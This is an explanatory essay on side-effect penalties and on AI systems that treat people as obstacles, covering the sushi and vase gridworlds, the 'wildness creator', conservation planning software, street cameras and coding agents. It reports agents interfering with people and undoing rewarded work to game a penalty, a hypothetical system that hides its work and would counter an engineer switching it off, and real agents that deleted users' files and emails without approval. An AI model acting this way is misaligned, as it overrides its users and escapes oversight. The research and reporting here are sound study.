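Engineers could leave the courtyard robot's goal as it is and add a second rule that deducts points when the robot changes things its task doesn't require it to change. Researchers call these changes side effects. The rule is attractive because designers don't have to list everything the robot should leave alone, which Russell thinks they will never manage. If locking people out counts as a large change, the robot might keep the gate open even though nobody mentioned the residents.

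### Penalties and baselines

The usual way to do this is an impact penalty. At each step the agent's score is

task reward − β × d(current state, baseline state).

The baseline is the state that designers compare with the current one, d measures how far apart the two are, and β sets how heavily to penalize that distance. In *Penalizing side effects using stepwise relative reachability*, Krakovna, Orseau and colleagues (2018) explain that the penalty should outweigh the little time an agent saves by walking into a vase as it crosses a room, but not the reward for making an omelette, which requires breaking eggs.

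The simplest baseline is the state of the environment when the agent began. Amodei and colleagues warned that an agent penalised for any distance from that state would resist all change, including changes made by people. In *Preferences Implicit in the State of the World* (2019), Shah, Krasheninnikov and colleagues tested such an agent in a simulated room where a toy train ran round a track. The agent immediately broke the train, because a broken train stays in one place.

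The inaction baseline is the state the place would be in now if the agent had done nothing since it started. The train would still have moved, so the agent gets no penalty for that movement. The stepwise inaction baseline is the state the place would be in if the agent had done nothing in its latest step only. The agent then gets a penalty for each change only once, when it makes the change.

### How big is a change?

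Designers also have to choose d. One option is unreachability, or how hard it would be for the agent to return to the baseline state. If it can never return, the penalty is at its maximum, whether it has broken one vase or a hundred. An agent whose task requires one irreversible action therefore has no reason to avoid others.

Krakovna and colleagues proposed relative reachability to fix this:

d = (1/|S|) × Σ max(R(baseline; s) − R(current; s), 0).

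Here S is the set of all possible states, |S| is the number of states, and the sum runs over every state s in S. R(x; s) measures how easily the agent can get from state x to state s, from 0 if it never can to 1 if it is already there. For each state, d counts how much harder it is to reach than it would have been from the baseline, or zero if it has become easier, and averages these amounts over all states.

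A room with two vases has four possible states, because each vase is either whole or broken. While both are whole, the agent can reach all four. If it breaks one, it can no longer reach the two states in which that vase is whole, so d is 1/2. If it breaks both, it can no longer reach three of the four, so d is 3/4. Unreachability would be 1 in both cases.

Attainable utility is a similar measure that replaces the states with a set of possible goals. It averages how much the agent's ability to achieve each goal has changed.

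### The sushi experiment

Krakovna and colleagues tested each combination of baseline and measure in a gridworld, a small board on which the agent moves one square at a time. In one test, a conveyor belt carries a dish of sushi one square after each move, and a hungry person eats the sushi if it reaches the end. The agent gets 50 points for reaching a goal square, and it can get there equally fast whether or not it takes the sushi off the belt on the way.

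A score of 1 meant the agent left the sushi alone, and 0 meant it took the sushi away. The researchers averaged the scores over 20 training runs that differed only by chance (20 random seeds). With no penalty, the agent scored 0.8. It usually left the sushi alone because it had nothing to gain from moving it.

With the starting-state baseline and either relative reachability or attainable utility, the score fell to 0. The agent loses points once the person has eaten the sushi, because it can no longer reach any state with sushi in it. It keeps those states within reach by taking the dish off the belt. The researchers tried eight values of β between 0.1 and 300 and kept the one that worked best for each penalty, so a badly chosen β can't explain the result.

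This is exclusion by cause. The penalty was meant to make the agent more careful, and it doesn't refer to the person. But eating changes the room, so the penalty led the agent to take the person's food.

Unreachability avoided the problem only because it was too crude to affect the agent's choices. The agent can't return to the starting state whatever it does, so the penalty is always at its maximum. Both inaction baselines did nearly perfectly with every measure, because the person would have eaten the sushi anyway and the agent isn't penalized for letting it happen.

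### Undoing good work

The inaction baseline has a different problem, which researchers call offsetting, where the agent undoes what it was rewarded for doing. In another test, the belt carries a vase that will fall off the end and break, and the agent gets 50 points for taking it off. The vase would have broken if the agent had done nothing, so an intact vase counts as a deviation, and the agent loses points for it at every step. With several of the measures, the agent took the vase off the belt, collected its reward and then put the vase back to break.

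The same could happen to a person. Suppose a robot gets a reward for opening the gate for a resident who has lost her key. Without the robot she would still be outside, so once it has the reward, it can reduce its penalty by putting her back outside.

With the stepwise baseline, the agent is penalized once for moving the vase and gains nothing by putting it back. But undoing an effect is sometimes useful. Krakovna, Orseau and colleagues (2020), in *Avoiding Side Effects By Considering Future Tasks*, describe an agent that opens the front door to go shopping. If it leaves the door open, the wind will knock over a vase. The stepwise baseline penalizes the agent for this when it opens the door, and shutting the door afterwards doesn't reduce the penalty, so the agent has no reason to shut it.

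The researchers first favoured the stepwise baseline, but by 2020 they preferred to compare with inaction from the beginning and rely on the task reward to stop the agent from undoing its good work. Lindner, Matoba and Meulemans (2021), in *Challenges for Using Impact Regularizers to Avoid Negative Side Effects*, objected that a reward large enough to do this might also lead the agent to ignore other harm, and concluded that offsetting remained unsolved.

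They also point out that doing nothing isn't always safe. A self-driving car that does nothing on a highway will probably crash. This could be serious for people who depend on a system. If an AI runs a village's water pump and the pump stops whenever the AI does nothing, the baseline is a village without water, so the AI isn't penalized for cutting the supply.

### What counts as interference

The 2020 paper formally defines what went wrong in the sushi restaurant. Interference means departing from a default course of action, such as doing nothing, for some purpose other than the task. To test for it, you remove the task reward and leave only the extra reward meant to make the agent safe. If any course of action then scores higher than the default, the agent has an interference incentive. An agent with no task has no good reason to touch the sushi, so if it does, the safety reward must be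 the cause.

In this paper, the agent gets extra reward for keeping future tasks possible. An agent that breaks a vase, for example, can't put flowers in it later. On its own, this reward also creates an interference incentive. The agent has a reason to stop somebody from eating sushi, because no future task can involve the sushi once it has been eaten. Krakovna and colleagues therefore added an imaginary reference agent that has followed the default so far. The real agent gets credit for a future task only when both agents have completed it.

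If the real agent needs n steps to complete a future task and the reference agent needs n′, the real agent's credit is γ^max(n, n′), where γ is the discount factor. This is at most γ^n′, the credit it would get by following the default. The agent gets no credit for saving the sushi, because in the reference agent's world the person has already eaten it.

In a new version of the sushi test, the agent without the reference interfered once per episode on average, and the agent with it never did. When the researchers estimated the reward with a small neural network, which could work in larger environments, the averages were 0.64 without the reference and 0.05 with it. The agent with no safety reward also never interfered, because its fastest route did not disturb the dish.

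The proof that the reference agent removes the incentive covers only deterministic environments, where the same action always has the same result. Krakovna and colleagues give the example of a person who walks into a room and knocks over a vase one time in ten. The agent shouldn't prevent the accident when it would have happened, and shouldn't break the vase itself when it wouldn't have. To do both, it has to compare its effects with what the person would have done on that occasion, and the researchers don't know how to arrange that outside a simulation. This is a serious gap if the aim is to protect people, since people are seldom predictable.

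These are early experiments on tiny boards. *A Definition of Catastrophic Performance* (2026) still describes the do-nothing baseline as typical of side-effect methods. *Small agents should know what their tools do* (2026) connects the concern to newer systems, AI agents that act by calling software tools.

### Baselines and reference dates

A restoration goal also has a baseline, usually a date. The Leopold Report chose the arrival of the first Europeans, and Russell's climate machine has to return the air to its preindustrial state. A starting-state penalty discourages changes made after the agent starts, but a restoration goal treats everything people have done since the baseline date as damage. If a family built a house after that date, the agent has a reason from the start to tear it down.

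The inaction baseline avoids this, but it includes whatever other people have done. Suppose officials evict a village in May and an AI system starts managing the valley in June. If the system did nothing, the valley would stay empty, so the baseline is an empty valley. The system would lose points for reopening the road for the families, because that would deviate from the baseline. Starting the system in April wouldn't help, because the officials would have evicted the village without it.

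The table shows what happens to the penalty in this valley if d is simply the difference in the number of people living there.

| Baseline | Villagers return on their own | The system removes villagers who have returned | The system helps villagers return |
|---|---|---|---|
| A date before anyone lived there | Rises | Falls | Rises |
| Starting state, before the eviction | Falls | Rises | Falls |
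| Starting state, after the eviction | Rises | Falls | Rises |
| Inaction | No change | Rises | Rises |

The inaction baseline gives returning villagers protection against removal. When the Jenu Kuruba families walked back into Nagarahole, a system with this baseline would have lost points for removing them but not for leaving them there. But it would also have lost points for reconnecting their water.

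Only one baseline in the table, the starting state before the eviction, favours helping people return. It has the same fault here as in the sushi restaurant, because a system would also lose points when a baby is born in the village.

*Autonomous Alignment with Human Value on Altruism through Considerate Self-imagination* (Tong, Lu and colleagues, 2025) tested a case close to the table's last column. In its gridworld, a person is already trapped in a large vat when the agent arrives, and the agent can free them only by smashing it. The agent's task is just to reach a goal quickly. In one layout the vat is in the way, and an agent with no side-effect penalty smashed it and freed the person 98.7% of the time, though it had no reason to care about them. With a side-effect penalty that used a stepwise inaction baseline, the agent left the vat intact and the rescue rate fell to 0.3%.

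They then added a term for how the agent's actions affect the other person, which the agent estimates by putting itself in that person's position. The rate rose to 99.8%. The board was only seven squares by five, but the result is what the definitions predict, because a person who was trapped before the agent arrived is part of the baseline, and a side-effect penalty doesn't apply to leaving them there.

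### Learning from the state of a room

Shah and colleagues wanted a robot to avoid only the changes that people would mind. They reasoned that people have usually arranged a place to suit themselves before a robot arrives, so the condition of the place is evidence of what they want. If a vase in the middle of a busy room is still intact, people have probably been avoiding it.

The algorithm assumes that one person, Alice, has been acting in the room for a certain number of steps and has mostly chosen actions that serve her goals. For each set of goals she might have, it adds up the probabilities of all the ways she could have brought the room to the state in which the robot found it. The robot then adopts the goals that make this state most likely and weighs them against its task.

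In simulations, the robot avoided the vase and left the toy train running. It also gave the train a fresh battery because Alice seemed to have used one, whereas relative reachability had discouraged this as a side effect. But when the vase stood somewhere Alice would never have walked, the robot could not infer from the unbroken vase that she wanted to keep it intact, and it broke the vase.

This method could work well in an inhabited courtyard, where chairs in the sunny corner and a worn path to the gate are good evidence that people want to sit there and to come and go. Krakovna and colleagues expected the method to cause interference because it relies on the starting state. The train example is evidence against this, although Shah's team didn't test a case like the sushi example, where a person uses something up.

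Inferring what people want from the state of their surroundings is likely to go wrong on land that officials have already emptied. *Reward-rational (implicit) choice* (2020) explains the method with a room that people can cross by a paved path or a carpet. If the carpet is "pristine and untrodden", the robot should infer that people chose to keep off it, and do the same. But the carpet would look the same if a guard had kept people off it.

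Suppose a robot finds an empty valley. Before considering that the valley is empty, it thinks there is a 50% chance that people want to live there. It assumes that the valley would be empty 5% of the time if people wanted to live there and 95% of the time if they didn't, so it concludes that there is a 95% chance they don't. If it also allows a 20% chance that officials cleared the valley regardless of what people wanted, that figure falls to 80%. If it knows that officials did this, it can't infer anything about what people want from the emptiness, and the figure is 50%.

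This problem gets worse the longer a place has been empty. Shah and colleagues found that the longer the robot assumes Alice has been around, the stronger the evidence that she cares about a vase she hasn't broken. By the same reasoning, a valley that has been empty for sixty years is stronger evidence that people want it empty than a valley cleared last spring.

The traces of an eviction can also mislead the robot. Lindner, Shah and colleagues (2021) extend the method to more complex simulations in *Learning What To Do by Simulating the Past*, and suggest that if the user put effort into something, the agent should probably do it as well. Rajasthan put great effort into the wall around Keoladeo. A robot that attributes the whole park to one person would take the wall as proof that she wants the herds kept out, and might offer to repair it.

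The same paper acknowledges that many people shape any real place, and that its model ignores the constraints they impose on each other. It says that fixing this will probably take new algorithms. In the meantime, a record of who lived in the valley and why they left would help, but the robot would then no longer be learning from the place alone, which was the method's appeal.

### When the task rewards absence

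An impact penalty doesn't change the task reward. The courtyard robot still saves 1 point for every hour the residents are locked out, so β has to be large enough to outweigh this gain. How large depends on the measure and the baseline.

Relative reachability does badly here because it measures what the robot can bring about. The robot holds the key, so it can always reach the state where the courtyard is open, even while the residents are stuck outside. The version that ignores how long it takes to reach a state gives no penalty for locking the gate. The other version multiplies reachability by 0.99 for each step. If the only two states are "open" and "locked", and the robot can switch between them in one step, locking the gate lowers the reachability of "open" by 0.01, so d, the average over the two states, is 0.005.

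With the inaction baseline, the robot loses 0.005 × β points for every hour the gate stays locked. If each step is an hour, β must be at least 200 to make locking the gate not worthwhile over a long horizon. With the stepwise baseline, the robot is penalized only once. A β of 200 then adds one point to the 20 it already loses by locking the gate, so it locks the residents out if it plans more than 21 hours ahead, instead of 20.

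Designers could instead measure what the residents can do, which is the idea behind giving bystanders empowerment. If d were 1 whenever the residents were locked out, any β of 1 or more would keep the gate open under the inaction baseline.

But raising β can also discourage the agent from cleaning. A courtyard that nobody cleans fills up with litter, so under the inaction baseline a broad enough measure counts cleaning as a deviation too. Lindner, Matoba and Meulemans warn that where small actions have large and unpredictable effects, an agent may do nothing unless β is very small, and then the penalty may be too weak to prevent harm. They expect this problem to get worse as agents become better at predicting the consequences of their actions.

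Krakovna and colleagues chose the highest β that still let the agent complete its task. That is sensible when the agent can do the task without removing anyone. The home system that has to clear the smell of paint can open a different window and let the baby sleep, and the courtyard robot can clean up after the residents. But if the task is to make the living room match a photograph with nobody in it, the robot can't finish while the grandmother is on the sofa, so the highest β that lets it finish also lets it remove her.

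*Calibrating Conservatism for Scalable Oversight* (Overman and Bayati, 2026) avoids fixing β, the weight of the penalty, in advance. It adjusts β while the agent is working so that the rate of bad outcomes stays near a chosen target. But somebody still has to record an exclusion as a bad outcome, and the villagers who left because the bus stopped running might never be counted.

*Core Safety Values for Provably Corrigible Agents* (2025) ranks several safety goals, such as keeping the agent's off switch within people's reach, strictly above the task, so no amount of task reward can make up for violating them. If designers added "don't remove anyone" to those goals, the robot would have to leave the grandmother where she is, even if it never finished the room. But like the climate machine that is forbidden to kill anyone, it would still gain from getting her to leave in other ways, such as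 by turning the heating down.

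## Do AI systems for land, streets and tidying treat people as something to clear away?

In *Designing Autonomy* (2017), the landscape architect Cantrell, the historian Martin and the ecologist Ellis imagined a "wildness creator", an AI system that would look after a wild place by countering everything people do to it. Keeping a place wild takes more and more human work, such as reseeding the ground and killing invasive species, and they asked whether a learning system could take over. The wildness creator was a thought experiment; nobody has built one, and they don't recommend building one.

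The goal is unusually explicit, though. Inhabiting the Anthropocene's *Designing Autonomy*, a commentary on the paper, quotes its definition of a system that sustains wildness by "enhancing nonhuman influences while countering all forms of human influence". The system would control sensors and machinery on the site and learn for itself which strategies work. Zona-M's *Automatic Wildness Creators?* (2020), a blog post by the technology writer Marco Fioretti, summarises its functions:

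- cancel the noise people make and block their artificial light
- remove objects people leave behind and filter out pollution, including visitors' waste
- help other species and natural processes carry on without direct human help
- look for further human influences and learn how to counter them
- hide its own work from human observers

Any visitors would find a place that seemed to run without human influence. In time, people would no longer be able to understand how the system worked.

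People interfere with this goal through what they do. A quiet hiker who takes her rubbish home interferes very little, while a family living on the site would make noise and light every day. The summary provides for visitors but doesn't mention residents, much like the US Wilderness Act. Hiding the machinery resembles the Leopold board's advice to keep tractors out of visitors' sight.

Even the visitors who are permitted to enter bring noise and litter. A system that learns its own strategies could clean up after them or find ways to discourage them from coming. The permission constrains the system, but the goal still favours keeping them out. An engineer who comes to switch the system off is also a human influence, so on a literal reading of the goal the system should counter her too.

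### Second thoughts about the wildness creator

The three had doubts of their own. In *Artificial Intelligence*, an article for The Atlantic, Yong reports that they didn't claim anyone could ever build such systems on a meaningful scale. Cantrell told him the paper was partly tongue-in-cheek and that this was "not the direction I want to see us going". He worried about managing ecosystems heavily "just to take the humanity out of them". Martin thought people should work out how to coexist with other species. The Harvard Graduate School of Design, where Cantrell taught at the time, noted that the paper doesn't advocate the idea as a solution.

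Ellis was more intrigued. He told Yong that even well-meaning managers end up making a place conform to what their culture values, and that a machine might find approaches no human would. But people would still have to choose what the machine is rewarded for. The commentary in Inhabiting the Anthropocene contrasts the wildness creator, which has no clear end state or limits, with a driverless car, which has a clear destination and must follow the rules of the road. For example, it is unclear whether the system could kill some animals if their species became too common. A response in the same journal, *‘New Wilderness’ Requires Algorithmic Transparency* (2018), calls in its title for people to be able to see how such algorithms work.

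Eric Higgs, who studies ecology and philosophy, raised the objection most relevant to residents. He told Yong that conservationists had learned from hard experience that protection works only if people care for their land and its animals, and that the wildness creator "is a denial of that". The villagers who cut the grass at Keoladeo are a small example of what he meant.

Six years later, Zhang and Cantrell (2023), in *Cultivated Wildness*, replaced the single machine with many smaller ones, such as floodgates, drones and robotic arms. Each would learn separately and share what it learned with the others. They also dropped the aim of countering human influence. In their version, people, plants and machines all shape a place, and the result matches nobody's original plan. They doubted that anyone was doing this yet.

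They did have a working example of one component. Scientists at the University of Virginia had trained an agent to control the valves on two ponds in a simulated stormwater system based on one in Norfolk, Virginia. The agent earned reward for preventing flooding overall and for keeping the ponds at a set depth. After rain, it repeatedly opened and closed the valves to let the water out a little at a time. This caused minor floods downstream, although the total volume stayed below a threshold.

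Zhang and Cantrell found this strategy interesting because engineers usually think about the volume of floods rather than their frequency. People living downstream might object to it. A score based on total flooding treats water in a home the same as water in a marsh, and in the simulation the agent learned to accept small harms in one place for a better total. Zhang and Cantrell went on to imagine agents that deliberately flood chosen parts of a city to create new habitats. They also warned that the real environment has no "reset button", unlike a simulation, which researchers can restart as often as they like.

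### A map of land to restore

Officials already use planning software for conservation. *Global priority areas for ecosystem restoration* (Strassburg, Iribarrem and colleagues, 2020) contains the best-known example, a world map meant to show which farmland people should turn back into forest, grassland or marsh first.

They divided the land into squares of about 5 by 5 kilometres and identified 2,870 million hectares that people had converted to crops or pasture. For each square, they estimated which ecosystem had been there before human settlement. An optimisation program then chose where to restore, using three criteria:

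- Biodiversity, measured by how far restoration would reduce the expected extinctions among 20,319 species of mammals, birds and amphibians.
- Climate, measured by how much carbon dioxide the restored land would take up in the long run.
- Cost, meaning the future farm profits that people would give up, plus the expense of the restoration work.

"Global priority areas for ecosystem restoration" found that restoring the best 15% of converted land could prevent 60% of expected extinctions and take up 299 billion tonnes of carbon dioxide, or 30% of the increase in atmospheric carbon dioxide since the Industrial Revolution. With 5% of the land restored, the paper's preferred plan was up to 13 times as cost-effective for biodiversity as spreading the work evenly.

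People affect this calculation only through costs. Suppose two plots would save equally many species and store equally much carbon, and replanting either would cost $1,000 a hectare. The first is a soy farm with expected profits of $4,000 a hectare. The second feeds families who sell very little of what they grow, so its expected profits are only $400 a hectare. The total cost per hectare is $5,000 for the first plot and $1,400 for the second, so the program picks the second, regardless of how many people live there.

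Strassburg and colleagues treated cities differently, putting urban areas in the same category as rock and ice, land that nobody can restore. A farming village's fields can therefore become a priority but a town can't, however many species once lived there. They also defined pasture broadly. Where the natural vegetation should have been something other than grassland, one cow per square kilometre was enough for grassy land to count as pasture, and so as a candidate for restoration.

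They acknowledged that the analysis ignored social equity, cultural priorities and land tenure, and wrote that planners must take account of the free, prior and informed preferences of Indigenous peoples and local communities. They also tested versions in which higher yields on the remaining farmland made up for the lost harvests. When each country did this within its own borders, the environmental results were within 3% of the unrestricted plan. This is encouraging for the food supply, but an individual farmer may still lose her field while yields rise on someone else's.

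### The dispute over the map

In *Restoration prioritization must be informed by marginalized people*, Fleischman, Coleman and colleagues (2022) argued that policymakers shouldn't use the map in its current form. They thought that aiming for conditions before settlement implied removing people. Their example was Kerala, a state in southern India with 33 million people, where the map ranks most of the land as a priority. Farmers there grow trees and crops together on land that is already rich in species and carbon, and the critics saw no reason to replace these farms with old-growth forest that would take centuries to develop.

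Fleischman and colleagues also thought lost profit was a poor measure of what people stood to lose. Families eat much of what they grow, and poor farmers can't afford the inputs that would give them high yields, so their land looks cheap. They also often lack secure titles or money for lawyers. The calculation left out the cost of changing land rights and resettling people, too. The researchers expected that cost to far exceed the value of the lost crops.

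Jonathan Doelman, a Dutch land-use researcher, raised a separate, factual objection in Mongabay's *Who decides on priorities for ecosystem restoration?* (2022). He said the map's makers had assumed that every hectare of converted land held 6 tonnes of carbon, whatever grew there. A study in Indonesia had found between 37 and more than 100 tonnes per hectare where farmers mixed trees and crops. If farmland already stores that much, restoring it gains less, and overlooking this is much like the courtyard robot's mistake about the weeds.

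Strassburg's team answered one group of critics by rerunning the analysis with 40 tonnes for mixed landscapes, and found that the total stayed within their original margin of error. They told Fleischman and colleagues that restoration can create jobs and strengthen communities "when properly planned and implemented", and that they had meant the maps only as a starting point. Several of the critics accepted that the team didn't want to dispossess anyone, but Fleischman worried that the team couldn't control what others did with the map. He said that in India each call for more forest brings a new plan to plant trees, often on land that Indigenous people also claim.

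Schultz, Brockington and colleagues (2022), in *Recognizing the equity implications of restoration priority maps*, then checked where the priority areas are. (Brockington also compiled the eviction reports with Igoe, and Fleischman was on this team too.) About 85% of the squares in the top 15% are in the tropics. Countries with a larger share of top-priority farmland tend to be poorer, more populous, more unequal and less able to feed themselves. Within tropical countries, among roughly 820,000 squares, those with more people or less economic development were also more likely to be top priorities.

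The optimisation program had no information about how many people lived anywhere, so it can't have selected land on that basis. Warm, wet land supports many species and many farmers, and low farm profits reduce its cost. That is enough to put poor people's land near the top of the list. Even if developers leave people out of a system's objective entirely, the plan may still fall most heavily on a particular group.

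None of this shows that the map has displaced anybody. The software ranked land, and what happens to a village in a red square depends on whether a government or an investor acts on the ranking, and on what terms. But the critics have a good point that if local people are consulted only after the priorities are public, they have to argue against a plan already published in a scientific journal. The same optimisation framework can also include benefits to people. Strassburg and colleagues report that planning work in the Caatinga, a dry region of Brazil, added a criterion for reducing poverty through jobs.

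### CAPTAIN

A newer kind of planning software learns its policy by trial and error. *Improving biodiversity protection through artificial intelligence* (Silvestro, Goria and colleagues, 2022) introduced CAPTAIN, which uses reinforcement learning to decide which areas to protect. The University of Fribourg describes the training as a game that the program plays many times in a simulated world before anyone applies it to real data. The team has also used CAPTAIN for Madagascar, where the model drew on socioeconomic as well as species data, according to The Conversation's *We built an AI tool to help set priorities for conservation*.

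The latest version, which plans restoration, appeared in November 2026. Silvestro, Goria and colleagues (2026), in *Using Artificial Intelligence to Optimize Ecological Restoration for Climate and Biodiversity*, divide the land into cells and give each a level of human disturbance, δ, between 0 and 1. With real data, planners could base δ on land use or on human-footprint measures, some of which count residents directly. For each species, the number of individuals in a cell changes at each step according to

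new number = old number × (1 − S × δ) × G + arrivals,

up to the most the cell can support. S is the species' sensitivity to disturbance, also between 0 and 1, and G is its growth rate, which is greater than 1.

Suppose a cell with a disturbance of 0.6 and no arrivals has 100 plants with a sensitivity of 0.5 and a growth rate of 1.2. After one step there are 100 × 0.7 × 1.2 = 84 plants. Without the disturbance there would be 120.

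Because S and δ can't be negative, human disturbance in this model can only reduce a population or leave it unchanged. The model therefore can't represent useful fires or useful grazing, such as that of the buffaloes at Keoladeo. Such simplifications are normal in a planning model, and this one is probably about right for a cattle ranch in a cleared rainforest. But it assumes that disturbance never helps a population, and ecologists have often had to study whether that is true.

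Planners choose how much weight the program's reward gives to carbon, biodiversity and saving money. The carbon reward is a pristine-state objective because it measures progress from the land's present condition towards its "natural state", the one with no human disturbance.

The biodiversity reward depends on what share of each species lives inside restored cells, and it gives 64 times as much weight to critically endangered species as to the safest ones. Suppose all the surviving plants of an endangered species grow on one farm. However well the farmer looks after them, they add nothing to this reward until the program selects the farm for restoration. They then count in full, even if there are no more of them than before. There is a case for counting only restored land, since a careful owner can die or sell up, and restored land may be safer in the long run.

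Cost is the only part of the reward that might protect people on the land. Silvestro and colleagues say it could include buying the land and "displacing or removing the cause of disturbance", and they acknowledge that real costs depend on the legal and social setting. But this cost is the expense to whoever carries out the restoration. A family's loss counts only to the extent that someone has to pay for it, so families with weak legal rights are cheap to move.

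The team also wants to make expensive land easier to restore. Many projects depend on selling carbon credits, which pushes them towards cheap land. The paper proposes selling biodiversity credits as well, so that projects can afford places they used to rule out. That could be very good for rare species, and good for owners who are free to refuse a sale. But high costs have sometimes protected people who aren't free to refuse, as they seem to have done for five villages at Korup.

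CAPTAIN's agent can only choose cells. In the current experiments, all disturbance in a chosen cell disappears at once, so the agent can't stop logging there while letting a family stay. The paper mentions that planners could program partial or gradual reductions instead. The output is a ranking of cells, and the run on Brazil's Atlantic Forest was a proof of concept. People would still have to decide what "removing disturbance" meant in practice.

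### San José's cameras

In 2023 San José, California, began mounting cameras on city vehicles and testing software to recognise problems in the street. Governing reported in 2024 that the pilot was meant to help identify trash, graffiti, potholes and parking violations, as well as homeless encampments and the cars and recreational vehicles that people live in.

The city described this as a matter of speed. In an interview quoted in Nover's *Can AI fix your city?*, its chief information officer, Khaled Tawfik, said the aim was to be proactive, so that crews could deal with a pothole before anyone reported it. The reason Governing quotes for vehicles sounds less innocent: the city needed to know where they all were "so that we can manage them".

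San José's other plans suggest what managing them could involve. The mayor, Matt Mahan, was campaigning to "end the era of encampments". The council had agreed to develop rules that would ban RVs near schools and create new tow-away zones, and officials were planning to move about 1,000 people from the city's waterways into shelters. The city had around 6,300 homeless residents, about 70% of whom lived outdoors or in vehicles. Outreach workers told the Guardian, which first reported on the trials, that they feared the city would use the technology to punish homeless people and push them out.

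The software only labeled images. People chose the labels, and people would decide whether to respond to a label by sending a social worker or a tow truck. The mayor's policy didn't depend on the cameras, since a city can clear an encampment without AI, but the cameras could change how quickly officials find people and how many they find. Poor enforcement has protected some residents of parks for years, and people who sleep in vehicles may also depend on not being noticed.

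According to a U.S. Department of Transportation record (2025), the city later dropped encampments and graffiti from the pilot because of limited capacity and privacy concerns. It also blurred all personal information as it collected the images. The software recognised potholes with 97% accuracy, trash with 88% and RVs with 70%.

The same record mentions a concern that the trash detector might misidentify encampments, so dropping the encampment label may not protect the people living in them. If the software has no category for tents, it may classify a tent with belongings around it as rubbish, and the city may send a crew with a truck. Someone who cares about the people in the tent might prefer that the system recognise it, provided the city responds by leaving the tent alone or sending an outreach worker.

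In September 2025, *San José AI Road Safety Pilot Data Shows 97% Accuracy* (City of San José, 2025) still listed lived-in vehicles among the things the system was trained to spot, along with parking violations, illegal dumping and potholes. The trial was then in its second phase, with extra money from the Toyota Mobility Foundation. On the same day, a local television report, *San Jose pilot program using AI to detect roadway obstructions* (Dorsey, 2025), described the city as keeping its roads clear of "illegal dumping, lived-in vehicles and potholes". The wording was the reporter's, but it shows how easily people treat somebody's home as an obstruction once it is listed with potholes and rubbish. By November, when the city demonstrated a camera for *AI-powered cameras mounted on cars and street sweepers are spotting road hazards* (McMurray, 2025), the examples were road hazards and potholes.

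Data-Smart City Solutions, a Harvard programme, asks how the city can know that its list reflects what the community needs. In its field notes, it warns that residents' reports to the city show where people complain, which isn't always where the problems are. People who live in vehicles are more likely to be the subject of a complaint than to make one.

### AI agents asked to clean up

AI agents that work on computers are often told to tidy something, and a shared folder, like a courtyard, contains things other people have left there. An instruction as ordinary as "clean the folder" can lead an agent to run commands that permanently delete someone's work. OpenAI discusses this danger in its system card for GPT-5.1-Codex-Max, a coding model it released in November 2025.

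During training, OpenAI noticed that its coding models were more likely to attempt destructive actions when they encountered a user's edits. To fix this, it trained the model alongside a simulated user who kept making conflicting edits, and rewarded the model for leaving them alone. On the company's test of avoiding destructive actions, GPT-5-Codex scored 0.66, GPT-5.1-Codex-Max scored 0.75, and GPT-5.3-Codex, from February 2026, scored 0.88.

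The behaviour OpenAI noticed is about the closest that evidence on present agents comes to exclusion by cause. While finishing a job, an agent may undo changes a person has made to the workspace, but it doesn't remove the person. The test scores don't measure how often agents delete other people's files in ordinary use, but they do show that developers can reduce the problem through training once they have noticed it.

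Two well-known accidents began with a request to tidy up. In late 2025, a user of Google's coding tool Antigravity wanted it to clear a project's cache, and the agent ran the delete command on his entire D: drive. In February 2026, Summer Yue, who works on AI alignment at Meta, asked an agent built with the open-source program OpenClaw to suggest which emails she could archive or delete, and to wait for her approval. It began deleting emails without waiting, and she had to run to her computer to stop it. She thought the agent had lost her instruction when it condensed its record of a long session.

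In both cases the software deleted things using access that a person had given it. Neither accident looks like the result of a goal that rewards emptiness. One agent seems to have got a location wrong and the other lost track of a limit, and both destroyed their own users' belongings. These accidents also can't show how often agents delete things wrongly, because nobody reports the thousands of times an agent tidies a folder without a problem. There is little evidence that present agents tend to remove what belongs to third parties.

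### Household robots

Household robots get their instructions in a more limited form, at least in research. BEHAVIOR-1K, a benchmark by Chengshu Li and colleagues, contains 1,000 activities that the researchers chose by asking people what they wanted robots to do for them. Each goal is a set of conditions on objects. To pick up the trash, for instance, the robot has to get each listed piece of rubbish into the bin.

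A list of conditions avoids the problem with the estate agent's photograph, where the grandmother on the sofa counts as a difference. The list covers only what is on it, so a robot can put every can in the bin while she stays on the sofa. But the robot would also succeed if it shut her in the garden first, because the list doesn't include her. This exclusion by omission causes no trouble until she gets in the robot's way.

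The simulated houses in BEHAVIOR-1K contain no people, so a robot trained there can't learn to get rid of people or to work around them.

Habitat 3.0, a simulator that Xavier Puig and colleagues at Meta presented in 2023, includes simulated humans who walk about and pick things up. In one task, the robot has to find a person and follow at a safe distance. In another, the robot and a person work together to move objects to where they belong. The robot does better in this second task by helping its partner, though the goal still specifies only where objects should go.

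These benchmarks give no evidence that household robots treat people as clutter, but they could hardly have produced any. To test for this, researchers would have to put a person in the house whose presence makes the job harder, give the robot a way to make her leave, and see whether it does so.

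## Can an AI's objective be written so that people belong in the place?

If a test like that showed a robot getting rid of people, its designers would have to change its objective or limit what it may do. The simple courtyard example shows what happens when they try. In the original version, the robot loses 1 point an hour because four residents litter, and it can lock them all out for a one-time loss of 20 points.

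### Putting a value on presence

Designers could start by giving the robot points when people can use the courtyard. Suppose it gains 0.2 points for every hour that each resident is free to come in. With the gate open, it gains 0.8 points an hour from the four residents and loses 1 to their litter, a net loss of 0.2. Locking the gate then gives the robot a higher total score after 100 hours instead of 20. At 0.25 points per resident-hour, the gain cancels the loss, so locking the gate never gives it a higher score.

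But if each resident drops 8 pieces of litter an hour instead of 3, the robot loses about 2.7 points an hour to litter and still gains only 1 from the residents. After about 12 hours, it would again have a higher score if it had locked them out. A single messy resident is at risk too. If she drops 8 pieces an hour while her neighbours drop 3, the robot loses 0.67 points an hour to her litter and gains 0.25 from her. If locking out only her takes 20 points from its score, the robot makes up that loss after 48 hours.

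So enough litter can still outweigh the points for people's presence. Designers could set the weight on presence so high that no amount of litter would matter, but at 100 points per person-hour the robot might prop the gate open and try to attract the whole street. They also have to be careful about what earns the points, because a robot rewarded for the hours people actually spend in the courtyard could gain by locking the gate while they were inside.

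Ramirez, Hashemizadeh and Lacoste-Julien (2025), in *Position*, argue against using fixed weights for requirements that are meant to be non-negotiable when training neural networks. Developers often multiply a requirement by a fixed weight and add it to the score that training minimises. The weight determines how the requirement trades off against performance, but it doesn't specify the level the network must reach. In one of their examples, it took seven training runs to find a weight that removed at least half of a network's connections, as required, without removing far too many.

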